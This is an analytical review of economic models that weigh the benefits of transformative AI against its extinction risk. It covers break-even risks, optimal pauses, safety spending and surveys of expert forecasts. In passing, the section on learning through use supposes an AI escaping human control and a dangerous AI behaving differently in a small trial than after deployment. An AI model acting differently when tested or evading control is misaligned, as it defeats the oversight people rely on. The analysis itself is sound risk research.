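If life with AI were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would be 98.6%. If AI instead added only 20 years of life and left quality unchanged, the break-even risk would be 33%.

With equal quality, this is the formula from Jones's mortality model with no discounting and no births. A discount rate of 3% lowers the 97% to 44%. At that rate, the figure of 1,400 years hardly matters, because the break-even risk would be only 45% even if AI abolished death. If AI added 20 years, the break-even risk would be 15%.

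### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets the planner choose a launch date. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but 2.5% of the people now alive die in each year of waiting. The planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). At that rate she launches when the risk reaches 19%. If it falls by 50% a year, she waits until it is 3.4%, which doesn't take long. If it falls by only 1% a year, she launches at 69%, because people are dying faster than the risk is falling.

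Bostrom adds three assumptions, one at a time. He discounts future years at 3%, assumes life after AI is twice as good, and lets each extra year of life add less value than the one before. The next table shows the delays he finds. The break-even risks for building now rather than never follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Delay: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Delay: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Delay: 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Delay: 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
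|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14 years |
| Plus 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years | 76 years |
| Plus doubled quality of life | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None | 27 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 32 years |

Discounting lengthens the delays because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies far in the future. A better life after AI shortens them, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, the planner would wait for the risk to drop below 34% even if that life were infinitely good, because waiting improves her chance of reaching it.

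For the last row, Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, based on studies of how people value length of life. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Under his function, that gamble is not worth taking, but it becomes worth taking if the chance of death falls to 40% and the years are treated as already discounted. Nobody has data on how people value centuries of extra life. If someone valued 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, their break-even risk without discounting would be 50%, and if they valued them 10% more, it would be 9%. Capping the value of a whole life would therefore restore much of the caution that capping each year's utility cannot.

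In these tables Bostrom writes "never" only where safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by any fixed percentage a year, it eventually becomes small enough to justify launching, so the conclusion that forgoing AI is wrong is almost built into the model. Some of the delays are still so long that they amount to forgoing AI. With 3% discounting, equal quality and a 95% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 784 years. At the model's constant death rate, about 25 of today's eight billion people would live to see the launch.

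### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, AI is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

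In Bostrom's model, the planner should pause before deploying the finished system for nine months if the initial risk is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. If she can also speed up development, then at 50% she should get the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

A pause of 1.3 years recurs throughout Bostrom's results because the two fast phases end then. He gives reasons for the order of the phases but no data on their length, so his argument supports some pause at that stage more strongly than it supports any particular number of months. The best length also depends on medicine. If other treatments cut the death rate to the 1,400-year level when the pause began, the best pause at a 50% initial risk would be 6.3 years.

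In another version the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is, and runs tests that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. She launches early after repeated passes and late after failures. In a scenario where the risk falls by 10% a year before the system exists, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%.

### The old, the sick and the badly off

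The average of 40 remaining years hides large differences between people. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under Bostrom's rule without discounting, someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost thirteen years.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick can't wait and the poor have less to lose. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. He doesn't calculate how much earlier the launch should be.

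Giving priority to the worse off can make the best date for transformative AI earlier or later, depending on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, priority goes to the old, who gain from faster development. If a life is complete at about seventy, priority goes to the young, who may lose the decades they could otherwise expect, and the best date moves considerably later. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now accompany it, and he cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

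The study is good evidence that very old people still value their lives. It gives less support to the claim that their interests favour building transformative AI quickly, because patients who would give up hardly a month of life for better health may also be reluctant to risk all their remaining time for the chance of a better life.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes the most forceful criticism. He objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish, and replaces people's actual preferences with a count of good years. If ordinary people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question rather than name even 1%. Neither he nor Bostrom has survey evidence on this. Häggström also says that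 nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and that Bostrom never mentions consent.

Bostrom does consider concern for relatives. He expects its effects to roughly cancel, because people who love their grandchildren have a reason to delay and people who love their parents have a reason to hurry. Häggström notes that this argument covers only relatives who are already alive.

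Some readers who commented online on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that its person-affecting assumption settles the answer before any calculation starts. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to work out the parts separately. He added that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. In the preface to the forum version, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for later work that might never happen.

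Bostrom's first timing model can show how much a little concern for the future would change the results, which neither side's argument does. If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for people now alive is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19%. If they would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait 19.6 years and launch at a risk of 6.3%. This modest sacrifice reduces the risk by two thirds because life expectancy changes little around the best date. However, 39% of them would die before the launch, instead of 21%.

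Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The arithmetic is then the same for a 96% chance that everyone dies as for an AI that is certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second case monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. He also sees a moral difference between killing people by lottery and letting technology advance. His reply is fair for the simple model, but the later models also treat a given chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of that share of people.

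Some readers thought death was not the worst case, because a badly designed AI might keep people alive in misery. If failure meant 40 years as bad as present life is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 94%. With 1,400 such years, it would fall to 49%.

Bostrom says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström finds this disclaimer too convenient, since policymakers may remember the surgery comparison but forget the paper's assumptions. Those assumptions matter more than the detail of the later models. A 50% risk may be worth taking if they hold, but the paper gives no estimate for cases where they don't.

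### People who do not exist yet

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more. Counting future people makes the planner more cautious if those people would exist unless AI killed everyone, but less cautious if AI would allow many more people to exist.

Suppose N0 people live at any time without AI and N1 with it, and their lives are equally good. Each year's total welfare is the number of people times the utility u of one life. The planner builds if

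(1 − δ) × N1 · u/ρ > N0 · u/ρ.

Utility and the discount rate cancel, which leaves

δ* = 1 − N0/N1.

The break-even risk is 50% if AI doubles the population and 90% if it allows ten times as many people. Bounded utility does not keep this risk low, because it caps each person's utility but not the number of people. Growiec and Prettner's planner, who accepts a risk of only 0.28% at γ = 1.5, would accept 50% if AI also doubled the population immediately.

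But larger populations take time to grow, so the discount rate matters again. If a tenfold increase arrived all at once after 100 years, the break-even risk would be 77% at a discount rate of 1%, 31% at 3% and 6% at 5%.

It is also far from certain that AI would increase the population. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, so the argument depends on AI making room for people who would actually be born, for example by opening other planets to settlement. It also requires the planner to care about total welfare. If she averages welfare over whoever is alive, N1 and N0 drop out and the earlier thresholds still apply. She may also value making people happy without seeing particular value in creating more happy people. There is little to dispute in the arithmetic, so someone who rejects the 90% figure probably rejects the total view behind it.

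### Stagnation as a lost future

Writers on existential risk usually count the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. By that definition, never building transformative AI could be one. If a society without it would stay on one planet forever, while a society with it could support a million times as many people, forgoing AI would lose nearly as much potential welfare as extinction. A planner who cares about total welfare and doesn't discount the future would then prefer a 99.9% risk of extinction to the certainty of staying on one planet.

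But the same concern for the far future usually favours caution over speed. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile from an impersonal point of view if they make existential catastrophe less likely. Suppose civilisation could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one part in a hundred million of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much, in expectation, as a ten-million-year delay. The argument supports a long delay but not a permanent one, because a society that never builds transformative AI would lose that whole future.

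Whether refusing transformative AI today means stagnation depends partly on whether the larger future is possible without it. In these models, societies that forgo it still grow at about 2% a year. Over thousands of years, they might settle other planets. N0 should therefore be the population that such a society would eventually reach, which may be far larger than today's.

The other claim is that nobody would reverse the refusal. Suppose there is a chance b that it becomes permanent and loses everything, and that otherwise a later generation builds AI at a risk δ′. If the delay itself costs almost nothing, building now is better only if

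δ < 1 − (1 − b)(1 − δ′).

With δ′ at 2%, the limit is 12% when b is 10% and 51% when b is 50%. Extinction is permanent but a ban may not be, so a planner who expects her successors to be free to lift it has much less reason to gamble.

Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. A public campaign might attach a lasting stigma to the technology, or a worldwide enforcement system might leave nowhere for development to continue. Each generation in power might also postpone the launch for its own reasons. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single actor or international body controls the timing, as the planner in these models does.

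The comparison changes again if AI could have a future of its own. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI that replaced humanity might still build a flourishing civilisation, unlike an asteroid that destroyed all complex life. If the successors' welfare were a share a of what humanity would have achieved with AI, the break-even risk would be

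δ* = (1 − N0/N1)/(1 − a).

When N1 is ten times N0, setting a at 5% raises the break-even risk from 90% to 95%, and at 10% or more the planner builds at any risk. In the comments on the post, a critic objected that nobody has shown AI civilisations to have comparable value, or AIs to have any moral value at all. The post's author answered that nobody has shown the opposite either. That supports being uncertain about a, but its expected value could still be almost anything, including less than zero if the successors suffered. The post calls human extinction a disaster for the people alive at the time, and suggests that they should favour faster development if they put the risk below about 15%.

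### Rich and poor

Jones's point that poorer people have reason to accept more danger also applies to his single gamble. The next table extends that gamble to different starting incomes, assuming growth of 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, and average US consumption of $40,000.

| Consumption per year | Log utility | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 42% | 22% | 21% |
| $20,000 | 39% | 15% | 10% |
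| $40,000 | 36% | 10% | 4.9% |
| $80,000 | 34% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| $160,000 | 32% | 4.9% | 1.2% |

Under log utility, the poorest and richest groups accept fairly similar risks. At γ = 2, the poorest accept 17 times as much risk as the richest. A planner who uses one average consumption level will therefore be too cautious. If half the population consumes $10,000 and half $160,000, adding up their welfare at γ = 2 gives a break-even risk of 10.7%. A single person consuming the average of $85,000 would accept only 2.3%.

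These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because at γ = 2 Jones's function undervalues the lives of people with low consumption. The table also applies the same AI-driven growth rate to everyone's consumption. If poor people receive little of the growth, they have little reason to accept the danger.

### When only a few people gain

An uneven distribution can justify forgoing AI even when there is no danger of extinction. Suppose everyone consumes the same amount today, and that AI halves the consumption of 90% of people and multiplies that of the other 10% by k. Under log utility total welfare rises only if

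0.9 × log(1/2) + 0.1 × log k > 0,

which requires k to be greater than 2^9, or 512. At that point average consumption is 52 times what it was, and the planner is still indifferent.

At γ = 2, no value of k is large enough. Halving consumption lowers each loser's utility by 1 unit, or 0.9 averaged over the whole population. Utility has a ceiling, so each winner can gain at most 1 unit, which adds no more than 0.1 to the average. If half or more of the population loses half its consumption, no gain to the rest can make up for it. At γ = 1.5, that threshold rises to about 71%.

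With redistribution, everyone can be at least as well off as before if k is 5.5 or more, because restoring the losers to their old consumption costs each winner 4.5 times their original consumption. When k is 512, the transfer takes less than 1% of what the winners consume. When k is 100 and there are no transfers, both planners would refuse even perfectly safe AI. With equal sharing at the same k, everyone would consume about ten times as much as before, and the planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of 28% under log utility or 13% at γ = 2, if consumption otherwise stayed constant.

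The models that use average consumption implicitly assume that this sharing happens. An all-powerful planner could arrange it, but in practice the winners might refuse to pay, particularly if AI had made other people's labour worthless and removed their bargaining power.

Longer lives raise the same problem. If only a tenth of people received Bostrom's 1,400 years and the others kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. Yet nine people in ten would live no longer, and unless AI improved their lives in some other way, they would have no reason to accept any risk.

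## Waiting for lower risk, and paying for it

A planner who finds AI too dangerous today may still want it later. Safety research could lower the risk while she waits, or experience could show that the danger was smaller than she feared. She could also pay to reduce the risk. But people in a growing economy accept less risk from AI as time passes, so a planner who waits can end up never building it, even if the technology becomes safer.

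### Pausing before switching AI on

In Jones's model, the planner runs AI for a limited time. Houlden adds a pause before she switches it on. During the pause, consumption grows at 2% a year while safety research lowers the yearly hazard AI will bring. Once AI is on, the hazard stays where it was at the end of the pause, and consumption grows at 30% a year until she switches AI off.

He first considers a six-month pause that cuts the hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the most favourable case, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. In others it lowers that value by around 0.4%, because the growth arrives later. By his figures, the pause is worthwhile only if curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9%.

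Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with a hazard that falls by 10% or 20% a year. His original program could return a pause that was better only than slightly shorter or longer ones. The corrected code from August 2025 searches for the best pause overall, which in some cases is longer than zero.

A calculation from the same ingredients shows how long such pauses might be. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year. At γ = 2, the best pause is about 24 years with a discount rate of 1%, 14 years with 2% and 5 years with 4%. At γ = 3 and a discount rate of 2%, it is also between 14 and 15 years. With γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate, the planner runs AI for about six years after the pause, with a total extinction risk of 1.5%. Without the pause, she would run it for two and a half years, with a risk of 2.4%.

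The same calculation casts some doubt on Houlden's six-month results, which his correction doesn't mention. At γ = 2, it gives a gain from the pause of less than 0.1%, whereas he reports a loss. Either his description leaves out a detail that matters, or those results need recalculating too.

### A threshold that falls while the planner waits

Houlden's planner can stop after a few good years. Waiting is less attractive when the planner cannot stop, as in Jones's single gamble. Jones assumes the gamble happens today, but his formula applies equally well to later dates, when people start out richer and closer to the ceiling on utility.

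At γ = 2, after t years of ordinary growth at 2%, the break-even risk is

δ*(t) = 16.7 · e^(−0.02t) / (350 − 8.3 · e^(−0.02t)).

This is 4.9% today and 1.8% after 50 years. For any γ above 1, the shortfall from the ceiling shrinks at (γ−1)g0 a year, and the break-even risk falls at almost exactly the same rate. The next table keeps Jones's other assumptions, including 10% growth with AI.

| Curvature | Break-even risk today | In 50 years | In 100 years | Year after which a 1% risk is too high |
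|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 36% | 33% | 31% | About 19,000 |
| γ = 1.5 | 10.3% | 6.0% | 3.6% | 226 |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 78 |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 0.25% | 0.03% | 16 |

Waiting therefore helps only if the risk falls faster than the threshold. Suppose AI built today would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that this risk falls towards zero at a continuous rate of 5% a year. At γ = 2, building AI becomes better than forgoing it after about 24 years, when the risk and the threshold are both about 3%.

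But year 24 is only the first date at which building is no worse than never building. The risk is still falling faster than the threshold, so the planner does better to wait longer. Her best date comes when

δ(t) = δ*(t) × (r + (γ−1)g0) / (r + s),

where r is Jones's effective discount rate of 2% and s is the rate at which the risk falls. With s at 5% and γ at 2, she launches when the risk is 57% of the break-even level. The formula is approximate, because it treats the value of the future with AI as constant, but it agrees closely with a direct search for the best dates.

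| Curvature | Best date to build | Risk at that date | Gain in welfare over never building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility | Now | 10% | 41% |
| γ = 1.5 | Year 21 | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| γ = 2 | Year 43 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| γ = 3 | Year 183 | 0.001% | Almost none |

At γ = 1.5, the planner does best by building in 21 years. Building now is slightly better than never building, since the 10% risk is just below the 10.3% threshold. At γ = 3, she formally prefers to build later, but she would wait 183 years for almost no gain, which is hardly different from never building. Once γ reaches 3.5, the threshold falls by 5% a year, as fast as the risk does, and she never builds.

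### When later becomes never

The calculation assumed that research could eventually remove all the risk. If some risk always remains, the threshold will sooner or later fall below that remaining level, and the planner should then forgo AI permanently.

Suppose the risk again starts at 10%, but only the part above a floor shrinks at 5% a year. With a floor of 1% and γ = 2, building AI is better than forgoing it only between about year 44 and year 59. Before then the risk is too high, and afterwards people are too rich to accept even the lower risk. With a floor of 2%, building is never better. The risk takes about 42 years to fall to 3%, by which time the highest acceptable risk is only about 2.1%, and that soon drops below the floor.

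Even between years 44 and 59, building transformative AI is only slightly better than forgoing it. At most, the threshold exceeds the risk by 0.03 percentage points, which makes building worth about 0.01% more. A floor of 1.04% would eliminate this window. The dates are also sensitive to small changes in the rate of decline. If the excess risk fell by exactly 5% each calendar year, slightly faster than a continuous rate of 5%, the window would run from year 40 to year 63.

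Ordinary growth matters much more. Growiec and Prettner mention that growth without AI could slow as populations age and research becomes less productive. If growth fell to 1% a year, the threshold at γ = 2 would start at 7.3% and decline half as fast. With the 1% floor, the window would last from about year 10 to year 196. A society that expects little growth of its own can therefore wait for safer AI, but with steady growth it may no longer want AI by the time AI is acceptably safe.

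If AI would also halve the death rate, the threshold no longer falls towards zero. Under Jones's assumptions it starts at 29% and levels off at 25%, so a 10% risk is acceptable from the start. The best delay at γ = 2 shrinks from 43 years to about a year and a half, roughly as long as some of the pauses Bostrom recommends. These results assume that ordinary medicine never achieves the same reduction in deaths.

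### Learning whether AI is dangerous

In these examples the planner knows the risk and watches it decline. She may instead be unsure whether the technology is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the danger over time while deciding which parts of the economy should use the technology.

Their model economy has many sectors. Each can keep an old technology, whose quality grows at g0, or adopt a new one, whose quality grows faster, at gAI. There is a probability μ that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. In that case, the disaster arrives at a rate λ a year, and from then on every sector using the technology suffers damage. Each of these sectors has a probability η of being unable to go back to the old technology.

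As long as no disaster occurs, the planner becomes more optimistic. By Bayes' rule, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ) per year. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to 8%, and after 40 to 3%.

Let N and O be the quality of the new and the old technology, and d the yearly damage in a sector as a multiple of its output with the new technology. If the sectors don't differ in how well the new technology suits them, a sector should adopt when

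N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g0) + (d − 1) · N/(ρ − gAI)].

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the probability that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector unable to go back, multiplied by the sector's total loss if that happens. Adoption starts in the sectors with the least potential for damage and spreads as μ falls and N grows relative to O.

In the example, baseline growth is 2%, the discount rate is 4%, half of the affected sectors cannot go back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The times for full adoption below, about 40 and almost 60 years, match those Acemoglu and Lensman report. The other dates follow from their formula.

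| Share of sectors using the new technology | Growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All | Year 43 | Year 59 |

Adoption accelerates in both cases, because a planner who is nearly sure that the technology is safe can extend it quickly. The faster-growing technology reaches the first sectors sooner but takes longer to reach the rest, because damage grows with the technology's quality, so a sector that cannot go back loses more each year. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of total welfare, so a delay of a few years reduces that total relatively little.

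As the new technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption at any given date falls to zero. This is because a disaster would then cause almost unlimited damage, while a short delay hardly reduces the almost unlimited benefits the planner expects if no disaster comes. But as long as growth stays below the discount rate, every sector eventually adopts the technology, so the planner is delaying it rather than forgoing it. Even at 3.99% growth, half of the sectors adopt it within about 100 years and the last after about 113.

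The result also holds only if the damage exceeds a sector's entire output. In the example, if a disaster struck after full adoption, output minus damage would be negative for the whole economy. By this measure, which leaves out how people value survival, this is worse than producing nothing. If a disaster could at worst cancel a sector's output (d = 1), every sector would adopt after 18 years at 2.6% growth and after 9 years at 3.8%, so faster growth would only bring adoption forward. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves show that faster growth speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than output.

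They also find that private firms adopt the technology too early, because firms ignore damage to others. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this. If regulators cannot set a different tax for each sector, they can still keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

### When learning requires use

In this model the disaster arrives on the same schedule whether or not anyone uses the technology, and society learns just by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That seems reasonable for disinformation, but less so for an AI that might escape human control, since nobody can observe how a system behaves before it exists.

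The economist Joshua Gans has studied the opposite case, where regulators discover harms through real-world use. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, particularly if society can reverse it, because regulators discover problems sooner. The planner then learns nothing by waiting, so if she refuses AI today on the evidence she has, she will have the same reason to refuse it in fifty years.

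A small trial may be the way out, but only if she can survive its failure. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is deadly, in which case full deployment would kill everyone. At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts 4.9% at most, so she will not deploy it. Now let her run a limited trial. If the AI is deadly, the trial kills everyone with probability k, and otherwise reveals the danger, so that society abandons AI and carries on as before. If the AI is safe, she deploys it, which raises the value of the future by 5.1%. The trial is worthwhile if

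0.8 × 5.1% > 0.2 × k,

or when k is below about 20%. A trial that exposes a deadly AI in time in at least four cases out of five is therefore enough to reverse her refusal. If trials give no warning, k is 100%, and she never deploys AI at all. For harms confined to one industry, k may well be close to zero. For extinction, it depends on whether a dangerous AI would behave differently in a small trial than it would after deployment.

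### How much safety is worth

A planner can also pay to lower the risk instead of waiting for it to fall. Jones models how much she should spend, taking the development of AI as given, so forgoing it is not an option. The case for spending a lot is that if an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His baseline counts only people now alive.

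The planner spends a share s of GDP for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it the extinction risk, which now depends on her spending, either happens or disappears. She should spend until

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% (not the η of the learning model), δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of η = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180, the formula gives spending of about 1.8% of GDP.

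Jones's baseline is less cautious. The initial risk is 1%, money can eliminate half of it, and spending a full year's GDP halves the part that money can still eliminate. The best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he draws the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the draws.

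These figures, from the March 2025 version, appear to be much too high. At annual consumption of $56,000, spending 15.8% for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. Cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $25,000 per person, since Jones values the remaining life at $7.5 million by the end of the decade. The figures are probably too high because the formula measures the value of life against a single year's consumption, while the planner gives up a share of consumption in each of ten years.

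Dividing the value of life by ten corrects the mismatch and reduces baseline spending to zero. With Jones's other inputs, the planner spends nothing unless the initial risk is above about 2.4%. She spends 15.8% of GDP at a risk of 10%, and 8.3%, which he reports for a risk of 0.5%, at a risk of 5%. A little concern for future people restores some spending at low risk. If the planner counts one future generation as large as the present one, as in one of Jones's variations, she spends about 2.7% of GDP a year on a 1% risk, instead of the 29.5% he reports.

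The case for spending more than the world does now on lowering the risk is easier to make. Jones (2025) writes in the October slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, which is a third of 1% of US GDP, or a little under $300 per American. If each life is valued at $10 million, a year of such spending pays for itself if it lowers the extinction risk by 0.003 percentage points, or about 1 in 35,000.

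Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much their planner would give up, at most, to remove the risk entirely. Under log utility, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure is consistent with a discount rate of 3%, AI growth of 30% and a sacrifice that continues forever. At 30% growth, consumption recovers from an 87.5% cut in seven years, so the planner is in effect accepting a seven-year setback in exchange for certain survival. Unlike their thresholds at higher curvature, this result doesn't depend much on the scale of the utility function. With v at 6, as in Jones's calculations, she would still give up 80%.

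### When spending can replace forgoing

A planner may be willing to pay a lot for safety even when no one can provide it. If nothing lowers the risk, a planner who would give up 87.5% of consumption for certain survival must still choose between accepting the risk and forgoing AI.

Combining Jones's description of safety spending with his single gamble shows when spending changes the decision whether to build AI. Suppose γ is 2 and the initial risk is 10%. The planner can spend a share of GDP on safety for ten years and then build AI, or she can never build it. Ordinary growth over those ten years lowers her break-even risk from 4.9% to 4.0%.

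| Share of the risk that money can remove | Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Any | Forgo AI |
| 80% | 50% | Forgo AI |
| 80% | 80% | Spend 21% of GDP a year, then build at a risk of 2.3% |
| 100% | 50% | Spend 34% of GDP a year, then build at a risk of 0.9% |

In the first row, even unlimited spending would leave a risk of 5%, which is above the threshold. In the second, she could get the risk below 4%, but only by spending more than AI is worth to her. The last two rows show that very large spending can be an alternative to forgoing AI if research works well enough.

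She also has to know that the research has worked. Suppose she follows the plan in the third row, but the research might achieve nothing without anyone noticing, in which case she would build at the original 10% risk. The plan then beats forgoing only if she is at least 88% confident that the spending will lower the risk as expected.

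## Where current estimates of growth and risk fall

Estimates of the danger from AI in surveys and forecasting panels range from about 0.1% to 20%, and in most of the models the planner's decision changes somewhere within that range. Few of these estimates can be used directly in the models, because the planner needs the probability that everyone dies if society builds transformative AI, and most forecasters were answering a different question.

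### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. Its main question asks how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, according to figures given by Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

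The median had been 5% in 2023, but opinion may have moved less than this doubling suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In the new round, 51% did.

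AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses from December 2024. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the questions promote the idea of an existential threat. If many sceptics stayed away for the same reason, the risk estimates are too high, but nobody knows how the other 90% would have answered.

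*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Their median was also 10%. This is weak confirmation, since the models learned from text in which people discuss such estimates.

A planner who trusted all the researchers equally should use the mean of their risk estimates rather than the median. Expected welfare falls in proportion to the risk, so a 50% chance that the risk is 0% and a 50% chance that it is 20% is as bad as a risk known to be 10%. Using the survey's mean, she would put the risk at about 18%.

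However, the question combines extinction with disempowerment. Growiec and Prettner give both a utility of zero, but people who had lost control of their future might still have lives worth living. Suppose a 10% risk consists of a 5% risk of extinction and a 5% risk of disempowerment that leaves people with half the welfare they would have had without AI. The planner should then treat it as an extinction risk of about 7.5%.

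### Extinction if AI is built

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks about deaths, which are easier to define than disempowerment. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Both groups thought extinction was about a fifth to a quarter as likely as a catastrophe.

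FRI surveyed its 2026 panel between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.4%, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr.

These figures include futures in which nobody builds transformative AI. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If all of the danger came from such systems, the 5% estimate would be about 6% in futures where they exist.

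In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The rapid scenario describes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, which is close to transformative AI. If between 18% and 25% of such catastrophes meant extinction, as the 2022 answers imply, the extinction risk under rapid progress would be about 2% to 2.5%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different panels four years apart, but it comes closer to the planner's δ than any of the published numbers.

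Forecasters' track records do not yet show whose risk estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. In a separate project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A planner who gave the two groups equal weight would again use about 10%.

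Metaculus forecasters estimate that AI adds about 3 percentage points to the risk by 2100. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that this is probably too optimistic, because forecasters lose no points for underestimating the risk if everyone dies.

Growiec and Prettner also show how published p(doom) estimates might arise from their four steps to extinction. They match nine scenarios to estimates from people such as Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and Yann LeCun. But they chose the probability of each step themselves, and they warn readers not to attribute those probabilities to the people named. As far as they know, nobody has yet asked experts how likely each step is.

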